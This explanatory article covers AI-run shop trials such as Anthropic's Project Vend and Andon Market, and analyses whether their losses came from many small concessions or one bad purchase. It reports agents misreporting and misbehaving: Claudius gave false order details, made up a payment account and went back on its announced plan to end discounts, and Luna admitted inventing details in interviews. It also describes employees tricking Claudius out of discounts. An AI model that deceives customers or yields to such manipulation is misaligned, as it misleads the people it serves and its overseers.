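# Cumulative losses from many small decisions in AI-run business experiments

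## How the AI-run shops worked and how their money was counted

Since 2025, AI companies have tried letting small businesses be run by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The businesses include office vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. A model picks the stock, sets the prices and answers customers, with real money at stake, while people do physical work such as carrying boxes and making coffee. The best known trial is Project Vend, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began in its San Francisco office in 2025 with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems.

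Most of the shops lost money for at least part of their run. A shop can lose money through many small decisions that each looked sensible, through one bad purchase, or because its rent is more than it could ever earn. The bottom line may look much the same in each case. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what the systems could do and how their money was counted.

### One working cycle of Claudius

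In these trials, an agent is a language model that runs repeatedly, uses tools such as email and payments, and acts without a person approving each step. A model on its own only produces text, so software feeds it messages, runs the tool commands it writes, and returns the results as more text. Developers call the surrounding prompts, tools, notes and procedures the scaffolding.

Claudius, the agent in the first phase of Project Vend, was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that ran the office shop for about a month. Anthropic's June 2025 report on that phase, *Project Vend*, includes part of Claudius's instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also set storage limits of about ten products per slot and about thirty of each product in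 the inventory. The "vending machine" was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

A cycle starts when the model receives new information, such as a message on Slack, the office chat system, or a figure showing that an item is running low. The model reads this together with its instructions and whatever it retrieves from its notes, such as the current balance and projected cash flow. Then it chooses an action. It can search the web for suppliers, email a wholesaler, ask by email for someone to restock the fridge, change a price on the checkout system, or reply to an employee. When one employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it searched and quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. The result of each action comes back as text, and the model chooses again until it has dealt with the matter.

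The agent needed notes because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and the shop's full history would not have fit. The price paid for a crate of drinks three weeks ago, or a promise to stop giving discounts, can affect today's decision only if the agent wrote it down and now looks it up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, describes agents giving customers false information about their orders when the correct details no longer fit in the context window, or when the agent did not call the tool that would have checked them.

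Andon Labs staff did the physical work for an hourly fee, answered questions for free, and acted as the wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not reach the outside world, and nobody told Claudius that the wholesaler was Andon Labs. The shop therefore bought goods and labour, two of its main costs, from the company running the experiment.

Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that a human still had to complete each purchase, and Anthropic withheld a payment interface from Claudius in the second phase to keep a human in that role. The shops were therefore somewhat less than fully autonomous, but the human check applied to purchases, not prices. A person who completes purchases can stop an absurd order but has no occasion to look at a discount on a drink that is already in the fridge.

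### The later shops

Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend: Phase two*, in December 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs had kept changing the set-up, so there was no clear boundary between the phases. They switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and expanded the business to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. Claudius received software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, an inventory system that always displayed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing prices and deliveries. It could also create feedback forms and reminders, and it could use payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering. New prompts required it to check price and delivery time with its research tools before making an offer.

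Two more AI agents joined Claudius. Seymour Cash supervised it, setting targets and approving or refusing its requests. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods.

By then, Anthropic's employees had grown used to the shop and were testing it less, so Anthropic gave the Wall Street Journal newsroom control of an installation where reporters could try the set-ups from both phases. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the agent's job there as ordering inventory, setting prices and making a profit.

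Andon Market, a much larger undertaking, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. SFist describes the $100,000 as a spending limit, which differs from a starting balance. Luna found contractors and hired two full-time employees. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and the company formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

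Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. Luna's post *On Running a Real Business*, which the agent wrote 13 days in, lists access to the bank account, procurement, inventory and sales data, email, Slack, a phone system, hiring, schedules and the website. According to the post, no human approved that week's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand, and Luna turned to its "Board" only for things like a broken checkout tool. But an SFGate reporter, quoted at length in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), had the impression that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision.

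Neither account is strong evidence, because the reporter was describing a visit and Luna's text is a model's output about itself. Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara* reports that Luna told NBC News it had ordered products the store did not have, and later admitted to making up plausible details in interviews. The same article describes full financial autonomy within preset limits. This is probably the safest description, and it fits SFist's account, in which Luna made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking the store.

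The Stockholm café divides the work in a similar way but uses a different model. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona went live on 18 April 2026, after sourcing the beans, setting the menu prices, hiring the staff and applying for food permits. The café was still trading in November, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

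Vending-Bench, the oldest of the trials, is Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business. According to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*, it launched in late 2024 and covers one simulated year. Because the goods and customers exist only in software, Andon Labs can give one model after another the same task, which isn't possible with a real café.

| Trial | Dates | Model | Starting money | What the agent controlled |
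|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | About a month in 2025, including 31 March and 1 April | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Left blank in the published prompt | Stock, prices, orders, replies to customers |
| Project Vend, phase two | 2025; report dated 18 December | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | No separate sum in Anthropic's report | As in phase one, plus customer records and payment links; large decisions shared with a supervising agent |
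| Wall Street Journal newsroom | 2025, before 18 December | Claude, in the set-ups of both phases | No sum in Anthropic's report | Inventory orders and prices |
| Andon Market, San Francisco (Luna) | From April 2026; open in September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | $100,000 | Product range, prices, suppliers, hiring, shifts, website |
| Andon Café, Stockholm (Mona) | From 18 April 2026; open in November 2026 | Google's Gemini | A fixed initial budget | Menu prices, supplies, hiring, accounts, permit applications |
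| Vending-Bench | From late 2024 | Many, among them Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 | Simulated money | A simulated vending business |

### Revenue, margin, fixed cost and net value

Revenue is what customers pay. Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after subtracting what the item cost the shop. A fixed cost, such as Andon Market's rent, stays the same however much the shop sells. Net value is the shop's cash plus the value of its stock.

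A hypothetical shop opens with $1,000 in cash. It buys 100 cans of soda at $1 each, leaving $900 in cash and $100 in stock, so its net value is still $1,000. During the week it sells 60 cans at $2 each. Revenue is $120, the cans sold had cost $60, and the gross margin is 50%. The shop then pays $90 in rent. It ends the week with $930 in cash and 40 cans worth $40, for a net value of $970.

The cash balance fell by $70, but the shop lost only $30, because the other $40 was spent on stock it still has. Every sale made a profit before rent, but those profits totaled $60 and the rent was $90. At this margin, the shop would have needed to sell 90 cans, for revenue of $180, to break even.

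A falling cash balance is therefore not by itself a loss, since the cash may have become stock, or furniture and equipment. This matters most for a new store, which spends heavily on shelves and a first round of goods before it sells anything. Press reports on the San Francisco shop and the café often give the money remaining from the original budget, and that figure alone cannot separate what the business lost from what it bought. (Equipment is an awkward case, because net value as defined here leaves it out, and second-hand shelving rarely fetches what it cost.)

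A cash balance can also overstate how well a shop is doing. Observer mentions a customer who offered to pay the Stockholm café in advance for 300 coffees to give away. The payment would raise the cash balance immediately, but the café would still owe 300 coffees. Store credit creates the same kind of debt, which a sum of cash and stock does not include.

The method of valuing stock also determines when a loss appears. Anthropic charted Claudius's net value over time without defining the term, and in the caption attributed the steepest fall to a purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then priced below cost. The loss would appear as the cubes sold if the chart values stock at its purchase price, or on the day of purchase if it values stock at its expected sale price. The caption fits the second method somewhat better, but it is consistent with both.

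A shop's profit also depends on which costs are charged to it. During phase two, Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to put logos on tungsten cubes in-house, and Anthropic reports that this made it markedly easier to sell the cubes at a profit. It does not report whether the shop paid for the machine. If the shop did not, part of that improvement was a subsidy from the operator.

### Who ran the trials, and what they stand to gain

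Andon Labs was involved in every trial in the table. It was founded in 2023 and aims to build "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", according to *Andon Labs*, a profile on the site of its investor Y Combinator. A recruitment notice on the same site predicts that by 2027 the only software anyone will need around AI models is the safety protocols that align and control them, which Andon Labs says it is developing. Its vending machines stand in the offices of OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, so the companies whose models it tests also host its machines.

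The company has had a more direct stake since 14 September 2026, when it announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, phone, banking and a web browser so that other people can hand a business over to them. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. Three months earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that co-founder Lukas Petersson had told a conference of chief operating officers, speaking of the Anthropic vending machine, that he did not think humans could do much better. The founders say they do not want to build a chain of AI-run stores, and that they run these businesses because such businesses are coming anyway and someone should be watching closely.

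Andon Labs's 2025 safety report is blunt about failures, and the company sells testing and control, so it benefits somewhat when agents go wrong. It probably benefits most from an account of early failure followed by fast improvement. Claims of improvement therefore deserve closer scrutiny than reports of failure, especially where the model, the tools and the customers' behaviour all changed at once.

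Anthropic has a more obvious interest because it sells the model that ran Project Vend, the newsroom machine and Andon Market. Both of its reports treat the failures as largely fixable. They are candid and often funny about Claudius's mistakes, but they present charts and selected incidents, not the ledger an outsider would need to recompute the result. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls Andon Market "Anthropic-backed", but Observer and SFist attribute the lease and the money to Andon Labs. The most independent evidence comes from journalists who tested the newsroom machine or visited the shops, and they mostly saw a few days of trading or a single afternoon.

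## Telling many small losses from one large one

Slow accumulation is a loss made up of many small amounts, none a large share of the total. A single large loss comes mostly from one decision or a few. A standing deficit occurs when regular costs such as rent and wages exceed what the shop earns on its sales, so it grows even on days when the agent makes no mistakes.

A real shop can have all of these at once, so it helps to write the total loss L as a sum:

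L = (F − G) + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

F is the shop's regular costs over the period. G is the gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold) that the shop would have made without mistakes. Each d is the cost of one bad decision, compared with what a sensible shopkeeper would have done. If F is larger than G, the difference is the standing deficit. If G is larger, the shop would have made money without the mistakes, and it shows a loss only if they cost more than that profit.

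To find out whether a few decisions dominate, rank the d's by size and work out what share of their sum comes from the largest one, the largest five and the largest ten. The standing deficit stays out of this calculation because it does not come from the agent's daily choices. (Signing a lease is a decision too, but at Andon Market the founders signed it, not Luna.)

### Two shops that each lose $900

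Two imaginary shops have other sales that exactly cover their regular costs, so F − G is zero for both. Shop A buys bags of nuts at $5 each and sells them at a discounted $3.50. It makes 20 of these sales a day for 30 days, losing $1.50 on each of the 600 sales. Shop B buys 30 metal cubes at $70 each and sells them all at $40 each, losing $30 on each.

Both shops lose $900. In shop A, the largest loss is 0.2% of the total and the ten largest together make up 1.7%. In shop B, the purchase accounts for 100% of the total if it counts as one decision.

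Most real losses would fall somewhere between these. A shop that lost $450 on one bad purchase and another $450 on 300 discounts of $1.50 each would have a top share of 50% and a top-ten share of 51.5%. Ten medium-sized mistakes of about $46 each could produce the same top-ten share, so it helps to have all three shares. The number of losing decisions also matters, because a shop that made only eight bad decisions has a top-ten share of 100% even if every one was trivial.

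The categories have no natural cut-off. Twenty mistakes of $45 each also add up to $900, with any one of them making up 5% of the total and any ten making up 50%. Reporting those numbers is probably better than arguing over which category applies.

The two shops also differ in when someone could have stepped in. After ten days shop A has lost $300, and ending the discount then saves the remaining $600. A statistical alarm on the running total might catch this kind of loss. If shop B bought its cubes on the first day and nobody will ever pay more than $40 for one, it lost the whole $900 at the moment of purchase. However, shop B had to place a $2,100 order, which a person might well have looked at, while no transaction in shop A was larger than $3.50.

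### What counts as one decision

All these shares depend on how one counts losses. Suppose shop A's agent created a discount code on the first day, and customers used it at checkout from then on. That one decision led to 600 losses. Shop B's single purchase appears in its sales record as 30 separate losses of $30. Shop A loses $30 a day for 30 days, so its daily summary would contain the same figures as shop B's sales record.

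| Shop and unit of counting | Losses | Largest one | Largest five | Largest ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, by sale | 600 of $1.50 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| A, by day | 30 of $30 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| A, by discount code | 1 of $900 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B, by cube sold | 30 of $30 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| B, by purchase | 1 of $900 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shop B's mistake may have been selling the cubes for $40 each rather than buying them for $70, which could have been a fair price. The agent might have set the $40 price once for the whole batch or quoted it separately to 30 customers. Anthropic's caption on Claudius's real metal cubes does not settle this either.

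Insurers and courts have faced the same question with far more money at stake. According to a legal article on Mondaq, the British bank Lloyds TSB paid £125 million in compensation on 22,000 claims that it had mis-sold pensions. Its insurance policy made the bank bear the first £1 million of each claim. The largest claim was £35,000, so the insurers owed nothing if the claims were separate and almost the whole sum if they were all one claim.

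The bank argued that the claims belonged together because it had lacked a management training system and had failed to monitor its sales team. The Court of Appeal allowed the bank to treat them as one claim, as the law firm Reynolds Porter Chamberlain reported in *One Up For Lloyds* (2001). In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, overturned that decision. It regarded the poor training and monitoring as background, because the bank's liability came from each sales representative's failure to give a particular customer the best advice, and that failure was different in each case.

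Competent judges therefore disagreed about whether the same losses counted as one or as 22,000. The outcome depended on the wording of the policy. Another law firm's guide, Simmons & Simmons' *Aggregation*, notes that courts read clauses about an "originating cause" most broadly. Mondaq contrasts them with clauses about "one event", which courts read more narrowly. Shop A would have one loss if counted by originating cause, but probably 600 if counted by event.

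But tracing losses too far back makes the top share useless as a measure. Anthropic has speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests such as discounts. If so, every discount Claudius gave had a single cause that predated the shop, and the top share would be 100% however the money was lost.

A more useful rule is to count one decision each time the agent acted and could have acted otherwise. Issuing a code that customers enter at the checkout is one decision, while each discount the agent grants in reply to a message is a separate decision. Claudius gave both kinds of discount. It handed out codes, and Anthropic reports that it then let many other people cite those codes to get a lower price than it had already quoted them.

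This rule helps identify the remedy. Cancelling the code ends shop A's loss at once. If the agent had instead granted 600 separate requests, refusing one would save $1.50 and leave the agent just as likely to grant the next, so someone would have to change its instructions or tools.

The rule is less clear when the agent fails to act. If shop A's agent checked its accounts every evening and left the code running, it arguably made 30 decisions, but if it never checked, it made one. The sales record would be the same in both cases, so only a log of the agent's activity could distinguish them.

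### Plausible decisions and correct ones

A decision is individually plausible if a reasonable reviewer would approve it after seeing only that decision and the information available at the time. It is correct if it leaves the shop at least as well off as any alternative would have.

The outcome of a decision does not always show whether the decision was plausible when it was made. An agent might restock the fridge the day before the office unexpectedly closes for a week, which is a plausible decision that turns out badly. It might also order 30 of something without checking demand or price and make money because they all happen to sell, even though no reviewer should have approved the order.

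The difficult part of the definition is "the information available at the time". It makes more sense to include whatever the agent could have found in its own records with a quick search, not just what was in its context window when it acted. Otherwise, an agent that never looked anything up would pass every review, because it would never have seen any facts that counted against its decisions.

The simplest case is a discount for a loyal customer. Suppose a bag of nuts costs the shop $5 and normally sells for $7, and the agent sells it to a regular for $5.50. The shop still earns 50 cents and pleases someone who comes in every day. Most reviewers would approve this discount, even if the agent offered it again the next day.

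Suppose the shop makes 600 such sales in a month and has regular costs of $1,200. At the normal price, the sales would have earned $1,200 and the shop would have broken even. At the discounted price they earn $300, so the shop loses $900. It never sold anything below cost, and each of the 600 decisions would have passed review.

The discounts' share of that $900 loss depends on what the customers would have done without them. If a quarter of them would not have paid $7, the shop would have sold 450 bags at full price, earned $900 and still fallen $300 short of its costs. The discounts would then account for $600 of the loss, and the other $300 would be a deficit the shop would have had anyway. A sales record isn't enough to settle this, because it covers only the prices the shop charged.

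A repeated order is harder to judge. An agent might see four cans of cola left and order 30, having forgotten that it ordered 30 two days earlier. A reviewer who saw only the stock count would approve the second order. But that order fails the test if the first one is in the agent's email or notes, because the agent could have found it there. If the agent never recorded the first order and has no other way to find it, the second order passes, and the mistake was not recording the first.

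A price quoted without looking up the cost may sound the most reasonable of all. Suppose a customer asks for a metal cube and the agent offers one for $40. The customer is delighted, and nothing in the agent's friendly reply looks wrong until the reviewer finds the supplier's $70 invoice. In Anthropic's account of the first phase, Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes "without doing any research".

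An agent that did not know an item's cost could not have intended to sell below it. If the agent did know, a reviewer might accept that it took the loss on purpose, as shops sometimes do to attract customers.

The original shop A is a poor example of plausible decisions. Its losses were small and numerous, but each came from selling $5 nuts for $3.50, and anyone who checked the cost would have asked why. Whether a loss is spread over many decisions is separate from whether each decision was plausible. A rule against selling below cost would stop shop A's losses on the first day but allow every loyal-customer discount.

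Whether a decision looks plausible also depends on whether it is judged as a single sale or as a policy. Claudius offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, which would be a common enough perk for one member of staff. As a policy it fails review because, as one employee pointed out to Claudius, about 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, so the discount cut prices for nearly everyone.

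A 25% discount reduces gross profit per item by more than 25%. On an item with a gross margin of 40%, it leaves the shop 15 cents of gross profit for every dollar of the normal price instead of 40, so the shop would have to sell about 2.7 times as many items to earn the same gross profit. Any item with a normal margin below 25% would sell at a loss. A reviewer should do this calculation before approving a discount policy, but has no reason to do it when approving one discount for one employee.

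### Kahn's argument about small decisions

In "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (*Kyklos*, 1966), the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn described how sensible small choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells this example and quotes the essay.

The train was the only way to reach Ithaca in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people took it only when they couldn't go by car, bus or plane. The railway did not earn enough to continue, and it closed the line in May 1959, to the travellers' dismay.

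Each traveller decided about one trip at a time and assumed the train would still be there next time. No single trip noticeably affected the railway's survival. But the railway had to decide whether to run the line at all, and it based that one large decision on total ticket sales. Nobody asked the travellers whether they wanted to lose the train. Kahn's general point was that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with 100x, they would not necessarily have voted for that result. He blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose.

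Kahn proposed a test for whether closing the line had been a mistake. Each resident would ask himself how much he would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the answer was more than he had actually been spending, the closure was to that extent a market failure. Kahn asked himself this and found that he would have pledged more. This is fairly weak evidence because it is one man's judgment after the fact. Pledges could also have exceeded past spending without covering the cost of running the trains, so the line might have closed even after a vote.

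Small choices can also change which later choices make sense. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a summary of Kahn's argument, describes how railways that lost passengers to cars and planes found it harder to attract capital and good managers. Service got worse, which made it even more sensible to take the next trip by car.

Much of this also applies to a shop with one agent. The agent in the loyal-customer example answers one person at a time and never has to decide whether to give up $900 this month. Earlier discounts may no longer be in its context window when it considers the next one. One concession can also affect later ones, as when Claudius's discount codes gave other customers a reason to ask for lower prices.

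But Kahn was writing about many separate buyers. A traveller in Ithaca who foresaw the closure could not have prevented it by buying one more ticket, so on a sunny day it still made sense to drive. The travellers needed a way to commit themselves together, which is roughly what the prepaid tickets would have provided. A shop's agent, by contrast, makes all the pricing decisions itself and is supposed to make a profit for one business. If it added up its discounts and found that they were ruining the shop, it could stop giving them.

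Claudius did not reliably act on what it had worked out. After an exchange about the staff discount, it announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days. An agent that does not carry a decision over from one week to the next behaves a little like many people deciding separately, even though it is a single system with a single balance.

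Kahn's argument about the railway and its travellers arguably fits the shop and its customers better than it fits the agent. Each employee who talks the price down gets a cheaper snack and has almost no effect on whether the shop survives. If enough of them do it, the shop closes, and they may regret losing it.

Researchers on health behaviour have since applied Kahn's phrase to a single person who makes each choice without enough regard for the future. A smoker who decides about one cigarette at a time is in this position, and so is a shopkeeper who decides about one discount at a time. Neither needs anyone else's cooperation to stop.

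In management research, *The tyranny of small steps* (Haraldsson, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar pattern that also does not require separate buyers. A series of small, possibly unrelated activities changes a system in a way nobody intended. Each is too small for the system's own monitoring to detect, but together they push the system past what it can tolerate.

On this account, whether a step is "small" depends on the monitoring as well as the amount. Suppose an owner asks to approve any transaction above $50. Shop B's $2,100 order for cubes goes to the owner, and none of shop A's sales do. Lowering the limit to $1 would send the owner all 600 of shop A's sales for the month. The owner would catch the nuts priced below cost, but with the loyal-customer discounts, the owner would probably approve all 600 requests.

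## Discounts, gifts and prices below cost in Project Vend

A concession is money that a shop gives up to a customer through a discount, gift, refund, store credit or price below cost. Claudius made many small concessions while it ran Anthropic's office shop in the spring of 2025. Anthropic charted the shop's net value from 13 March to 17 April. In the Inc. magazine article *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month*, Sherry read the chart as showing a fall from roughly $1,000 to around $770. That is a loss of about $230, or about $6.60 a day for 35 days.

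Many small losses or a single bad day could produce the same daily average, so the average alone doesn't show how Claudius gave the money away.

### From one request on Slack to many

Anthropic's video about the project follows an order for Swedish candy. Claudius was supposed to get a price from wholesalers before quoting its own, order the candy once the customer agreed, and take payment when the customer picked it up, according to *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, Learning Library's transcript of the video.

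This routine protects the shop only if Claudius finds out the wholesale price before quoting its own, and it skipped that step with metal cubes. Customers also paid last, after the shop had already bought the item, perhaps for that one person. Anyone who asked for a discount at that point was in a strong position, because if Claudius refused and lost the sale, it might not find another buyer.

Customers cited discounts Claudius had given to other people and got it to lower prices it had already quoted them. A discount offered in advance may attract someone who would otherwise have gone to the supermarket, but a discount given after the customer has accepted a price attracts nobody, and the whole amount comes out of the shop's gross profit. Anthropic does not report how many of these customers had already accepted the first price.

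The video also describes how one concession led to others. An employee told Claudius that they were Anthropic's leading "legal influencer" and talked it into creating a code that gave followers 10% off. When someone bought something expensive and mentioned the code, Claudius rewarded the employee with a free cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees then began claiming to be influencers too, or found other reasons to ask for coupons.

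Paying someone who brings in customers and offering a 10% discount are both normal business practices, but together they can easily cost more than the sale earns. Suppose the expensive item sold for $150 at a gross margin of 30%, and the cube had cost the shop $70. Both prices are invented, since the video does not include the real ones. The sale would normally earn $45. The discount code reduces that to $30, and the free cube turns it into a loss of $40. A reviewer who looked up the cube's cost might well approve the code but reject the cube.

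Someone reviewing the first request also couldn't have foreseen the requests that followed. Nearly all of Claudius's customers worked for the same company and used the same chat system, so news of a discount could spread quickly. The cost of the first code therefore includes some of the later coupons, although nobody could have calculated that amount at the time. The employee in the video, speaking from memory, thinks Claudius "went into the red after this". If Sherry's reading of the chart is right, that can't mean the shop was in debt.

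Some employees made up discount codes instead of asking for them, and Claudius accepted them, according to Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*. The article also describes one worker getting 100% off. Anthropic's report mentions free items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The free cube in the video, the one in Anthropic's report and the 100% discount could all be the same gift, so it would be a mistake to count them as three.

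The largest concession with a published figure was $200. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told CBS News in *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a member of his team had tricked Claudius out of that amount by claiming Claudius had already committed to a discount. CBS News does not date the incident but describes such scams as common in Claudius's early days. If the $200 was a reduction from the asking price, the shop probably lost less than that on the item.

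### The plan to end discount codes

Nearly every customer could get the 25% staff discount without having to persuade Claudius. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius replied that the employee had made an excellent point and that having so many customers from Anthropic presented "both opportunities and challenges". It announced its plan to end discount codes only after further discussion, and abandoned the plan within days.

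This relapse is probably the best evidence from the first phase that Claudius's losses built up gradually. A single bad discount could be an accident, but Claudius made the same kind of concession again after a customer had explained the problem and it had agreed and announced a remedy. Anthropic doesn't report how many codes Claudius issued afterwards or what they cost, so the relapse is evidence of a repeated mistake but not of how much money was lost.

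This could have happened in at least two ways. Claudius may have lost track of the plan, either because it never put it in its notes or because it never looked it up. Or it may have had the plan in its context and still agreed to the next polite request. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges for Claudius, which somewhat supports the first possibility, but it has not published the notes that would show what Claudius had in its context when it issued the new codes.

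In either case the plan was easy to abandon, because Claudius only had to agree to the next request for a discount. Anthropic describes an announcement to customers but does not mention any change to the shop's software that would have stopped Claudius from granting one.

### Sales that Claudius turned down

Claudius also missed chances to make money. One customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. Before delivery costs, the sale would have made a profit of $85, more than a third of the shop's loss over the whole phase.

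Claude raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It would have had to sell 189 of them at the extra 45 cents to make up for the profit it missed on the Irn-Bru.

Claudius also sometimes charged too much. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. CBS News quotes an employee who complained about paying $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish, though it is unclear when this happened. Sales like that one would have offset quite a few discounts.

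The missed Irn-Bru sale was a loss compared with what a sensible shopkeeper would have done, but it does not appear in Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value because the shop never had the $100. The chart therefore understates the cost of Claudius's decisions, and there may have been other missed sales that Anthropic did not report.

### The metal cubes and the net-value chart

The steepest fall on the chart came from the metal cubes. According to Anthropic, the craze began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Claudius started calling such things "specialty metal items". Lewis-Kraus was told that the cubes ended up on almost every desk.

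Lewis-Kraus writes that on one day in April, an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes reduced Claudius's net worth by 17%. This is very likely the steepest fall in Anthropic's chart, although he does not mention the chart. He also doesn't say what the shop was worth before the sale, which is needed to convert the percentage into dollars. The table shows three possibilities, using Sherry's total loss of $230.

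| Net value before the fall | Size of the fall | Share of the $230 loss | Net loss over all the other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $170 | 74% | $60 |
| $928 | $158 | 69% | $72 |
| $850 | $145 | 63% | $85 |

The middle row assumes that the fall took the shop straight to its final value of about $770. Sherry's dollar figures are approximate readings of a graph, so the percentages are rough too. But in all three cases, a single day accounts for well over half of the net loss, and the shop lost only about $2 a day on average over the other 34 days.

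On these numbers, the first phase looks more like a single large loss than a gradual one. I don't think the numbers are enough to be sure, because the $230 is what was left after the shop's ordinary profits had covered some of its mistakes. If the shop would have made $300 without Claudius's mistakes, then bad decisions must have lost it $530. If the cubes cost it $160 of that, the other $370 came from discounts, gifts and other errors. The cubes would then account for about 30% of the damage instead of about 70%, and the chart could look the same.

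A list of transactions would show which version is closer to the truth, but neither of Anthropic's reports includes one. Anthropic evidently counted discounts at some point, because its second report includes the fact that they later fell by about 80%. The report does not give the original number.

It is also unclear what happened on the day of the steepest fall. Anthropic attributes the fall to the purchase of the cubes, and Lewis-Kraus to their sale. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a decline after Claudius bought the cubes, a brief recovery, and then a sharp drop as it tried to boost sales. One guess that would reconcile these accounts is that the chart did not count the cubes as stock until they arrived. Net value would then fall when Claudius paid for them, recover on delivery, and fall again when it sold them too cheaply.

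The accounts also differ on whether Claudius set one low price for the whole batch or a separate price for each customer. The phrase "fire sale" suggests a single price, while Anthropic's description of Claudius offering prices in response to customers' enthusiasm suggests many small mistakes close together.

The loss on the cubes is the only part of the first phase's loss that can be estimated, and the available evidence suggests it was one large loss. The discount codes, the cuts to quoted prices and the staff discount lost money gradually. Their total is unknown, and could be less than the cube loss or more than twice as much.

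Other costs can't be assigned to either category. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app. Lewis-Kraus instead writes that Claudius itself sent money to the invented account, and that this contributed to the shop's cash-flow problems. Neither he nor Anthropic says how much money, if any, was misdirected. Anthropic hasn't published Andon Labs' hourly rate for restocking or the number of hours, so part of the $230 may have been a standing deficit. The $200 that Graham mentioned would be a large share of the loss if it dates from these five weeks, but it may not.

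### Helpfulness and missing tools

Anthropic has suggested two main reasons for the concessions. One is that Claude was trained to be helpful. Anthropic raised this only as speculation in June 2025. In December it wrote that it suspected the training was behind many of the problems, and that the models had made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The other is that Claudius lacked the right tools, such as the display of purchase costs it received in the second phase.

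The gifts are hard to explain by a lack of cost data, because Claudius didn't need to look up the cost of a tungsten cube to know that it was more than zero. Missing information doesn't easily explain the staff discount either, because Claudius went back to offering discounts after an employee told it the one fact it seemed to have overlooked. Anthropic also found that the same eagerness to please made Claudius an easy target for some Anthropic employees in the second phase, despite the newer models and the cost display.

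The cubes fit the other explanation better, because there is no sign that Claudius knew it was selling them at a loss. The invented codes are similar, since an ordinary online shop checks each code against a list and rejects any it does not recognise, whatever the customer says. A reliable record of past promises might also have saved the $200, because the employee's story depended on Claudius being unable to tell whether it had made the commitment.

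The helpfulness explanation doesn't easily account for the Irn-Bru offer. The customer was willing to pay more than six times the online price, so getting the drink would have been both kind and profitable. An agent that was too eager to please should have ordered it immediately. Perhaps Claudius was eager to give pleasant answers rather than to get things done. "I'll keep it in mind" and "you make an excellent point" are both pleasant answers, and no lasting change followed the second. This explanation covers more of the incidents, but I'm wary of it because it could explain almost anything Claudius wrote.

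The two explanations are compatible. An agent that tends to grant customers' requests will lose more money if it cannot see what each one costs. Anthropic lists over-helpfulness among the mistakes that better scaffolding could reduce, in this case through stronger instructions and regular reflection on how the business was doing. Separating the two causes would require testing the same model with the cost display but not the new instructions, and then with the instructions but not the display, while customers behaved the same way each time. Anthropic's results can't separate them because it changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months.

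Excessive helpfulness would probably cause frequent small losses, because customers often ask for favours. Missing cost data would probably cause larger losses, mainly on expensive and unfamiliar goods, because a model can estimate the cost of a can of soda fairly well but may be far off on a product it knows little about. This would fit the shop's small losses on discounts and its one large loss on metal cubes, although it is easy to make an explanation fit five weeks of results from one shop.

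### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try Project Vend. Joanna Stern, who hosted the trial, described it in the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The shop was a cabinet attached to a large fridge, with a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so it relied on people's honesty and a security camera that Stern had fixed on top. She also stocked the shelves. Claudius started with $1,000, and the trial lasted about three weeks.

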